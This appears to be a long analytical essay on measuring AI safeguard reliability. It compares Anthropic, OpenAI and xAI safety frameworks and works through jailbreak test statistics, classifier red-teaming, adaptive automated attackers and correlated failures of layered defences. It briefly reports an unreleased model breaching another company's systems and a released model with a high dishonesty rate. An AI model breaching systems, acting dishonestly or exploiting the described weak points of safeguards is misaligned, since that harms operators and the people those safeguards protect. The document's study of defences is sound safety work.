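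The red-teaming criterion is the closest to a failure probability, but it gives no figure for "highly unlikely." Anthropic did measure rapid repair. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into an older half and a newer half, then trained a classifier on the older attacks and variations of them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into service could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, raising the false refusal rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

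Anthropic then judged all the layers together, without estimating how much risk the refusal and the classifiers each removed. This avoids multiplying failure rates that may not be independent, but makes it harder to work out what happens when one layer fails. In the invented company's calculation, switching off the classifier raises the result from 0.01 to 0.5 breaches a year, an increase that a single judgment of the whole system does not show.

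Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, had 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could seriously weaken the argument. The company also promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

Anthropic has since changed its approach. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. It introduced Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Nine months earlier, the company had said that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk were not feasible. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical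 and biological weapons. The external reviewers should make the numbers more useful, since they can ask how Anthropic arrived at a figure and what would change it.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff measure each safeguard separately. They list the plausible ways a model could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each one. For every safeguard, they also choose a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it has to reach, but the framework gives no values for these thresholds. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk, the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place.

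For harm by malicious users, OpenAI can rely on one or more of three claims:

- **Robustness.** Users cannot get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring.** Software and staff stop or catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- **Trust-based access.** The people who have access to the model will not use it to cause the harm.

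One of these claims may be enough to address a particular route to harm, so a trained refusal could in principle be the whole argument for that route if testers found it robust enough. Anthropic gave refusals far less credit in 2025. Strict permissions come up mainly in the part of OpenAI's framework about misaligned models, which might cause harm without any malicious user. There OpenAI accepts the argument that a model cannot do something because the system gives it no means to do so.

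The framework's examples of evidence for robustness draw on both numerical approaches. They include red-teaming that measures "success per resources" (how often attackers succeed for a given amount of effort), the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments, and the results of public jailbreak contests. For account bans, OpenAI suggests measuring how easily testers can create new accounts without detection, much as Clymer and colleagues do.

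Version 2 also dropped OpenAI's earlier practice of retesting a model's dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on, an approach OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refuses the test questions gets a low score, but that score does not show how the model would respond if an attacker rephrased the questions.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, request more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk, and does not have to wait for the group. The board can reverse the decision.

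OpenAI may also require less of its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would then have to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Without numbers, OpenAI would find it hard to show that its safeguards are stronger, because the obvious way to do so is to attack both models and compare the results.

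In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and Europe. The company said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. In the new document, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it publishes neither the estimates nor the probability it would accept. Critics who say that every release assumes a number can cite this as a clear example.

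OpenAI uses tests and a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a new tier of dangerous ability. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record the reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold.

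Those conditions could partly replace a numeric target. For example, the invented company could write that its argument will fail if a public jailbreak keeps working on its agent for more than a week. Its staff or an outside reviewer could later check whether this had happened, even though the company had not estimated a failure rate.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, saying it needed a broader approach that covered both training and deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after signs that Astra might be critically capable at hacking. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI used the existing framework to approve Astra.

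OpenAI has since described parts of its new approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

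In November, OpenAI also began giving four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to evaluate its safeguards, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to safeguards that block misuse after release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the *Preparedness Framework* by then.

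### xAI's 1-in-20 threshold

One major developer, xAI (2025), did set a public number for refusals in its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*. xAI, which makes the Grok models, worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to write harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The restricted ones covered steps such as planning a weapon, getting around controls on supplies and working with dangerous pathogens. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

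The threshold did not apply to cyberattacks, for which xAI relied on what it called its basic refusal policy. Under this policy, it trains and instructs its models to decline clearly criminal requests. xAI considered this sufficient because outside tests had found that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional. It therefore relied on refusals partly because it thought their failures would do limited harm.

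Critics soon noticed that xAI had not said whether the restricted questions included jailbreaks. If they did not, the answer rate measures only how often the system answers people who ask for dangerous information openly, which serious attackers would not do for long. xAI said elsewhere in the document that it continually evaluated its models against jailbreaks, but it did not connect this work to the threshold.

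Adding jailbreaks to the test would not have solved the problem. If a test used 25 jailbreaks, and one worked on every question while the other 24 never worked, the answer rate would be 4% and the system would pass. An attacker who knew the working jailbreak could still get every answer.

The same rate can also have different consequences for someone who needs 100 answers. If the system always answers the same 5% of questions and always refuses the rest, this person gets five answers. If each attempt at any question instead has a 5% chance of success, they can get all 100 answers in about 2,000 attempts. A useful threshold would specify how many attempts an attacker is allowed.

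The invented company's refusal failed on 5 of 100 attacks, so it would just miss xAI's threshold of less than 1 in 20. With 4 failures it would pass, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence. xAI did not say how many questions its test contained or how confident it needed to be in the result.

A number also has to affect decisions. xAI's 2025 framework also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. Its model card, the document that reports a model's test results, gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but the stated limit had no exception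 for coding models. The model card also did not report whether the model had met the 1-in-20 threshold.

This episode partly supports both sides. The limit did not stop the release, so having a number did not guarantee safety. But because xAI had published the limit, anyone who read the model card could see that the company had exceeded it. If xAI had promised only "acceptable honesty", nobody could have shown that it had broken its promise.

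On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) published a new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* to comply with California law. It kept the 1-in-20 threshold word for word and still did not say whether the questions included jailbreaks. It also said that the benefits of releasing a model might sometimes outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified, so even a clear failure on a benchmark would not necessarily prevent a release.

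The next version of xAI's framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, dropped the threshold. It has no maximum answer rate and no limit on dishonesty (xAI, 2026). The company now says it estimates the probability and severity of each risk, adds a safety margin and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but it does not say how large a risk it would accept.

Two consecutive sentences about residual risk in xAI's new framework appear word for word in the framework OpenAI published a month earlier. In both, the company promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document has tables of such tiers, but xAI's has none.

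The new text is clearer about attacks on the safeguards than the old one. For cyberattacks, xAI says that it tests robustness against both public and non-public jailbreaks, trains its models to resist them, and uses filters and monitoring as well as refusals. These measures are better than relying on the basic refusal policy alone. But xAI could have added them and kept a numeric threshold, preferably one that specified the attacks, the number of attempts and the required confidence.

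### The frameworks compared

The table covers the documents that contain the most detail about how a company judges its safeguards.

| Framework | Main evidence | Testing under attack | Credit for layers | Numbers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 standard | Threat models, red-teaming, automated tests, speed of repair | Yes, by people and automated tests | Judged as a group | No target, but an estimate of how often public jailbreaks will work | Responsible Scaling Officer reviews changes that affect the argument |
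| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Safeguards Report with results for each safeguard | Yes, including success for a given effort | Measured separately, then judged together | A threshold for each safeguard, with no published values | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Risk estimates, capability tests, safeguard tests, monitoring | Tests safeguards, but does not specify the attacks | Judged together as residual risk | Estimates probability but publishes no limit | OpenAI, with recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group |
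| xAI, August and December 2025 | Answer rate on restricted questions | Yes, but unclear whether the answer rate includes jailbreaks | One rate for the system | Fewer than 1 in 20 | xAI, with "risk owners" for individual risks |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk estimates, benchmarks, red-teaming, monitoring | Yes, with public and private jailbreaks for cyberattacks | Judged together as residual risk | No published limit | xAI, with "risk owners" for individual risks |

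All three companies test their safeguards against attacks, but none publishes a calculation that multiplies the failure rates of separate layers. An engineer doing this calculation would have to find the rates in other documents and guess how often the layers fail together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to supplying this information, since each safeguard has its own measurement and threshold. Publishing those thresholds would show how much OpenAI expects of each safeguard without requiring it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

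### Legal definitions and safety margins

New laws are making these frameworks more alike. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and to publicly summarize the safety framework it maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI also refers to both in its recent frameworks.

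The California law, as xAI quotes it, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

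The definition has clear thresholds for deaths and damage but none for probability. One company could consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident material, while another set the threshold at 1 in 100. The sample objective from Buhl and colleagues combines a number of deaths with a yearly probability. Without both, no one can work out how much credit a safety argument's safeguards require. The invented company's data leaks would almost certainly be too small to count as catastrophic under the California law, so the company would have to choose its own target anyway.

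OpenAI and xAI both promise to include "appropriate safety margins" when they decide whether to accept a risk. A margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk, and neither company publishes either figure. The invented company can calculate its margin because it estimates 0.01 breaches a year and accepts up to 0.02. The true risk could therefore be twice the estimate and still meet the target. But the company tested the refusal with 100 attacks, which leaves enough uncertainty to cover the whole margin. It could discover that the margin was too small only because it had written down both numbers.

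Anthropic once had a numeric margin and found it hard to apply. An early version of its policy mentioned a sixfold buffer to allow for models becoming more capable with scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. The company thought the added risk was minimal at the time but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This case illustrates why companies hesitate to promise a number. It also shows the benefit of one, because Anthropic could compare its tests with the number and report where they fell short.

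OpenAI gives one example of a safety margin that needs no number. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as though it has, even without direct evidence. A company could apply the same rule to its safeguards by treating a refusal as broken whenever testers cannot rule out a universal jailbreak. But UK AISI had found such jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, so under this rule none of those systems' refusals would have counted as a barrier against a determined attacker.

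## Does a tested failure rate hold under attack?

A valve will probably fail about as often in service as it did in tests, but attackers search for weak points in a refusal. In its calculation, the invented company assumes that real attackers will succeed no more often than its test attacks did, which was 5 times in 100. The four positions differ partly on how wrong that assumption is.

### Two meanings of a 5% failure rate

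A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. A 5% failure rate across 100 attacks could therefore mean that every attack works one time in twenty, or that 5 attacks work every time and the other 95 never do. A test that sends each attack only once cannot distinguish between these cases.

An attacker can improve the odds of success by repeating a prompt or by choosing a stronger one. The table shows the chance of at least one success for someone who picks one of the 100 attacks at random and keeps sending it. The middle column assumes that success rates vary between attacks and average 5%. It uses a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, for which the chance of success within k tries is k ÷ (k + 19).

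| Tries | Every attack works 5% of the time | Attacks vary in strength | 5 attacks always work, 95 never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 84% | 5% |

Someone who copies one of the five working attacks from a forum will succeed on the first try, even though the last column looks safest.

The 99.4% figure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. A model that refuses one wording of a request will often refuse similar wordings for the same reason, so failed attempts tend to come in long runs. Attackers also learn from refusals, which can improve their later attempts, and a ban may stop them altogether. The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 were close to the middle column after ten attempts but well below it, at 63%, after a hundred.

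The company could find out which case it faces by sending each of its 100 attacks 20 times. If five attacks always work, it should block those five. If most of the 100 work about once in 20 tries, limiting retries would help more.

Independence between attempts makes it easier for an attacker to succeed once but harder to succeed at every step of a project. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a harmful project as a series of steps and assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, based on their most successful tester. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the steps are independent, but 60% if a single jailbreak works on either all of the steps or none.

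### Testing for rare failures

The company's 5 failures in 100 attacks give a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for the failure rate. A result of 50 failures in 1,000 attacks would narrow that interval to 3.7% to 6.5%.

The invented company also claims that only 1 in 1,000 attacks (0.001) get past both its refusal and its classifier. To show this directly with 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. At this confidence level, the number of failure-free tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed failure rate. If one attack succeeds, the company needs about 4,700 tests in total.

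A company can run 3,000 automated attacks quickly, but they may not count as 3,000 independent tests. Suppose the company takes 30 jailbreak techniques and applies each to 100 requests. If the results within a technique are correlated, the effective number of tests is roughly:

effective tests = 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, the company has about 59 effective tests, which can support a failure rate no lower than about 5%. With perfect correlation, it has 30, which can support one no lower than about 9.5%. Testing new techniques would therefore improve the evidence more than testing new requests would.

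*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how quickly testing reaches its limits. Regulators wanted some aircraft software to fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. The paper also shows that someone who began with no view about a system, and then saw it run for some period without failing, should expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. If the company's two learned layers stopped all 3,000 test attacks, there would be about a 50% chance that they would stop all of the next 3,000, which is three years of use at 1,000 hostile requests a year.

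This argument still allows modest credit for a refusal. The company's target allows a failure rate of 0.002 for its two learned layers, and showing that rate takes about 1,500 tests without a failure. A chatbot that might explain how to cause a catastrophe needs far more tests, because no permission check stands behind its refusal. With 1,000 attempts a year, an objective of 1 catastrophe in 10 million years, and the pessimistic assumption that every success leads to one, the safeguards could fail on only 1 attempt in 10 billion. Showing that would take 30 billion tests without a failure.

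All these numbers are valid only if the test attacks resemble real ones, a condition that Littlewood and Strigini also set. Running more tests with unrepresentative attacks narrows the interval without making it more accurate.

### What the classifier tests measured

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have some of the most detailed published results. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model gave harmful answers to 86% of them with only its trained refusal, and to 4.4% with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, although the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

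The successor system uses far less computation, adding about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A lightweight check reads signals already present inside the model and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older classifiers' rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The result is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to show how much better the new system is.

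These figures also depend on which attacks the testers count. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that human testers had written, with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards | Share of prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusal | About 14% |
| Trained refusal and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

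Trained refusal failed on 14% of the human testers' prompts, compared with 86% of the synthetic jailbreaks. But the testers had often changed their questions so much that even an unprotected model gave no harmful answer, while Sharma and colleagues had removed such prompts from the synthetic set. Only about 16% of the testers' prompts drew a harmful answer from the unprotected model, so refusal failed on about 14 ÷ 16, or 88%, of the prompts that could do harm. This is close to the 86% for the synthetic set, so in both tests refusal stopped only about one in eight effective attacks.

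The invented company should therefore check how many of its 100 test attacks would have obtained a record from an agent with no refusal training. If only 10 would have, the refusal failed on 5 of those 10, or half. The company's result does not change if only a tenth of the 1,000 real attacks would also work on such an agent, since 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 is still 50. But if all 1,000 would work, 500 get past the refusal and the result rises from 0.01 to 0.1 breaches a year, five times the target.

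Graders also have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. In the main contest that Sharma and colleagues ran, nine reports answered more than six of the ten forbidden questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, but none answered more than five at full detail. Some answers scored highly because they were long, though they contained little useful information. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. A test that counts every partial answer may therefore overstate the danger.

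A company also cannot carry a result over from one version of a safeguard to another. The classifiers that held out in this contest were a prototype that few companies could sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays old attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard. But an adaptive attacker keeps adjusting their attacks towards whatever the safeguard handles worst.

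In 2026, Anthropic built an automated adaptive attacker called Anvil, which uses copies of Claude to attack a protected model. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives results from three kinds of test on the same type of safeguard, a classifier meant to stop people from extracting the hidden reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards | Improvement |
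|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% | 79 times |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3 times |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% | 2.3 times |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% | No successes left |

Anvil's figures are the number of requests needed for half of its sessions to extract a substantial amount of reasoning. All the measures improved, so the fixed test showed the correct direction of change. But it greatly overstated the size of the change for Opus 5, where the success rate in real traffic was still about 20 times the rate in the fixed test. The comparison is rough, because the tests may count attempts differently and Anthropic made other improvements in the same period. If the invented company's 0.001 were too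 low by the same factor, the company would have 0.2 breaches a year, ten times its target.

A better attacker can also raise the failure rate of an unchanged safeguard. On 124 hacking tasks, Anthropic's previous automated system got a protected model to complete 75 (60%), while Anvil, with a similar budget, got it to complete 118 (95%). A failure rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard, and it means little if a safety case specifies only the safeguard.

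The result also depends on how long the test runs. The four people who answered all eight questions in the public chemical-weapons test did so in its last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had not changed the classifiers in the meantime. If the test had ended on day five, it would have recorded no complete failures.

Attackers with better tools or more information find more jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate version of the newer classifiers for which bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Experts outside the bounty programme found some with automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers at the British and American government AI institutes also found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that Anthropic gave these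 testers design details, unprotected models for comparison and direct access to classifier scores. An ordinary criminal would have none of this, so the testers' results do not show how often such a criminal would succeed. But because the testers did find jailbreaks, a bounty with no successful jailbreaks cannot support a claim that none exist.

### Automated and human red teams

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026.

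The comparison used three generations of classifiers and the same eight questions about biological weapons that Anthropic had given bounty hunters between April and September. For each of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, Anthropic compared the best human jailbreak with the best automated one. It reported that the automated jailbreak was better in 23 pairs and tied in one. The automated system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

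智东西 reports that people in one of those bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. The automated results suggest that much of the classifiers' apparent strength came from the testers' limits. A low discovery rate among human bounty hunters is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will hold against attackers who have capable AI.

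Automated testers do not replace human ones, however. When Anthropic sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, 30 appeared on both sides, 18 only among the humans' attacks and 6 only among Anvil's. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have missed. The humans found 48 strategies and Anvil found 36, so the estimated total is:

48 × 36 ÷ 30 ≈ 58

This suggests that both sides missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the two searches were independent, and the humans and Claude had probably learned from many of the same published jailbreaks. Neither search can reveal a kind of attack that both would overlook.

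In the hacking tests, outside experts reported success on 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried. Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 successes because the experts had used a second, less protected model for some of the work. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, but it understates how often an attack would succeed, because a criminal would be willing to use a second model.

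Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations within three and a half hours. This result is about as bad as it could be for a safety case that relies on a low failure probability against such an attacker. The safeguards still increased the number of messages needed for a hacking task by up to 28 times. Against a strong adaptive attacker, the chance of eventual failure may be close to 1, while the effort needed to cause it still depends on the safeguard. This evidence favours Clymer and colleagues' approach of measuring effort rather than a single failure probability.

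Attackers cannot simply use Claude to copy Anthropic's method. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, the safeguards blocked 97% of the red-team sessions, most of them at the first request. They would not stop someone who had an equally capable model without such safeguards.

### Can risk analysis handle attackers who choose?

Risk analysts had a similar dispute after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security used a formula much like the invented company's:

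risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for terrorism risk multiplies threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Cox (2008) criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. One of his main objections is that attackers respond to the defence, so an analyst cannot estimate the threat separately and then multiply it by the vulnerability.

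Suppose the invented company's 1,000 hostile requests arrive equally by chat and email, and its model fails to refuse 5% of each. The company then reduces the failure rate for chat to 0.5%. The formula predicts that the number of successful attacks will fall from 50 to 27.5. But if attackers notice and all switch to email, 50 will still succeed, even though both failure rates are correct.

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers may act on information the defender lacks, so even well-calibrated experts can give misleading probabilities. The company's 5% might be an accurate average over 100 attacks that the company cannot tell apart. An attacker can try all 100 on a spare account, find the ones that work, and use only those against a real target. Nearly every serious attack then succeeds. Brown and Cox recommend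 decisions that hold up under a range of possible attack probabilities.

This criticism applies only to requests from people who search for the model's weak points. Some customers ask for the wrong person's record by mistake, and an ordinary failure probability works well for their requests.

AI risk models have the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes most of them as snapshots of one likely attack against a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. A standard Bayesian network cannot include a feedback loop in which a stronger defence changes the attack and the new attack changes the defence. Analysts could add time steps or simulate both sides, but they would have to estimate many more numbers. The workshop paper also finds that test results cannot be used directly as the values a risk model needs, because most tests use simplified,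 controlled conditions.

Defenders of PRA can accept much of this and keep the method. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, concluded that no single method was likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk. An analyst can use game theory or a red team to work out which attack an opponent would choose, then use PRA to estimate what happens next.

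### Stating the attacker in advance

Nuclear regulators avoid having to guess how likely an attack is by requiring each plant to be able to defeat a specified kind of attacker, called the design basis threat. The US rules describe well-trained and dedicated people who are willing to kill or die, may have help from an insider, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. The exact numbers and equipment are secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests each plant's defences with mock attacks at least once every three years.

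Engineers usually set the probability of attack to 1 in this analysis and estimate how likely the defence is to stop the attackers. The result is a conditional risk, the risk if such an attack happens. The mock attackers can choose a weak path, which partly answers Cox's objection about choice.

An AI developer could do the same. Clymer and colleagues already specify an attacker, a novice with less than $30,000. The invented company might specify an attacker with $5,000, 40 hours, a few customer accounts, every public jailbreak and an automated attack tool, but no inside information. It would then hire testers who fit this description, let them adapt as they like, and record whether each one gets past both learned layers.

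This changes the unit from a request to an attacker. If the 1,000 requests come from 20 people who each make 50, the calculation becomes:

20 attackers × chance that an attacker gets past the learned layers × 0.01

The chance that an attacker succeeds has to be below 0.1 for the company to meet its target of fewer than 0.02 breaches a year, even if each successful attacker causes only one breach. To show this with 95% confidence, the company needs 29 independent attackers who all fail, which takes about 1,160 hours of testing. Showing that the chance is below 0.01 would take 299 attackers and almost 12,000 hours. Automated testing could make this cheaper, but repeated runs of one program don't count as independent attackers.

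The approach does not cover anyone stronger than the stated attacker. US nuclear plants do not have to defend against an enemy state, because the government takes responsibility for that. No comparable arrangement exists for an attacker stronger than the one described in an AI company's safety case. Anthropic says of its own protections that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", which is a good reason to date the attacker description and revise it when attack tools improve.

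Whoever defines the reference attacker also has an incentive to choose one they can defeat. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, criticised the nuclear regulator for revising its design basis threat in a way that appeared to base some changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against. AI companies choose their own reference attackers, so the same suspicion applies more strongly to them. An outside body could reduce that suspicion by setting the attacker's budget, skill and access before the tests begin.

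### Evidence that would settle the question

To test its predictions, a company could publish three failure rates before each release: the rate on a fixed test, the rate on an adaptive test, and the rate it expects in real traffic. A few months later, it would publish the actual rate in real traffic. If the adaptive test's rate stayed within a factor of three of the actual rate over many releases, the company could multiply the tested rate by three and use the result in its safety case. If the errors were much larger and went in both directions, no fixed multiplier would correct them, and an argument based on the tested rate would deserve very little credit.

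The company would also need to estimate how many successful attacks nobody noticed. One way is to hide known successful attacks among the logs before staff review them. Suppose the company plants 50, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 8 real ones. The reviewers found 80% of the planted attacks, so the best estimate is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 real successes. This works only if real attacks are as easy to spot as the planted ones, and the cleverest are probably harder to spot.

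To test Cox's objection, the company could improve refusal in chat while leaving email unchanged, then monitor attacks on both. A rise in email attacks would show that attackers had moved, and the size of the rise would show how much of the expected benefit the company had lost.

Attempts to build biological weapons are too rare to compare test results with real failures. Developers could instead check whether adaptive tests predict real failures across several common kinds of misuse, such as fraud, hacking and the extraction of hidden reasoning. If the relationship were similar for all of them, developers could reasonably apply it, cautiously, to rarer dangers. So far, Anthropic's results give little support for applying it that way. After the improvements, extraction attempts in real traffic still succeeded 8.1% of the time on Opus 5 but never on Fable 5.1, even though both models came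 from the same company and faced the same kind of attack.

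## Do safeguards fail together?

Suppose the invented company's test results hold up under real attack. Of 1,000 hostile requests, 50 get past the refusal, and the classifier on its own would miss 20. Between 0 and 20 requests could get past both layers, depending on how many of the classifier's misses are among the 50. The company's figure of one assumes that the layers fail independently.

When two layers face the same requests, the chance that both fail is:

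joint failure = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. ρ is zero if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to fail on the same requests. For the invented company, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.0305 × ρ.

| Correlation | Requests per 1,000 that get past both | Share of the refusal's failures that the classifier misses | Breaches a year |
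|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 1.9 | 4% | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 8% | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 0.62 | 20 | 40% | 0.20 |

The company misses its target of 0.02 breaches a year if the correlation exceeds about 0.033, which is very small. Even with 1,000 test attacks, the company could measure the correlation only to within roughly 0.06.

The last row is the worst case, in which every attack that defeats the classifier also defeats the refusal. The correlation is then 0.62, the highest possible with these failure rates, because the requests that get past both layers cannot outnumber those that get past the better one. The company would have 0.2 breaches a year with or without the refusal, so the safety argument should give the refusal no credit.

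### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. Some safety-critical systems ran several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and took a majority vote on the output. Engineers hoped that teams working independently would make independent mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why they generally would not. Some inputs are harder than others. Call the difficulty of an input the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two independently chosen versions both fail on that input with a chance equal to its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

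chance that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The probability that the versions fail together is at least the product of their individual failure probabilities, because the variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative. They fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of hostile prompts are easy to recognise and 10% are hard. A learned safeguard fails on 1% of the easy prompts and 41% of the hard ones, so it fails on 5% overall. Two such safeguards, trained separately, both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, of prompts. That is almost seven times the 0.25% given by multiplying their average failure rates. If one safeguard has failed, there is an 82% chance that the prompt was hard, so the other is much more likely to fail too. Their failures have a correlation of about 0.3, although neither safeguard influences the other.

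At the invented company, an attacker could write such prompts by using a customer's name and order number and writing like an ordinary customer, which would leave the model little reason to refuse and the classifier little to flag. If the same prompts were harder for the classifier by the same factor, it would miss 0.4% of the easy prompts and 16.4% of the hard ones. Its average miss rate would still be 0.02, but the two layers would fail together on 0.0068 of requests, and the company would have 0.068 breaches a year.

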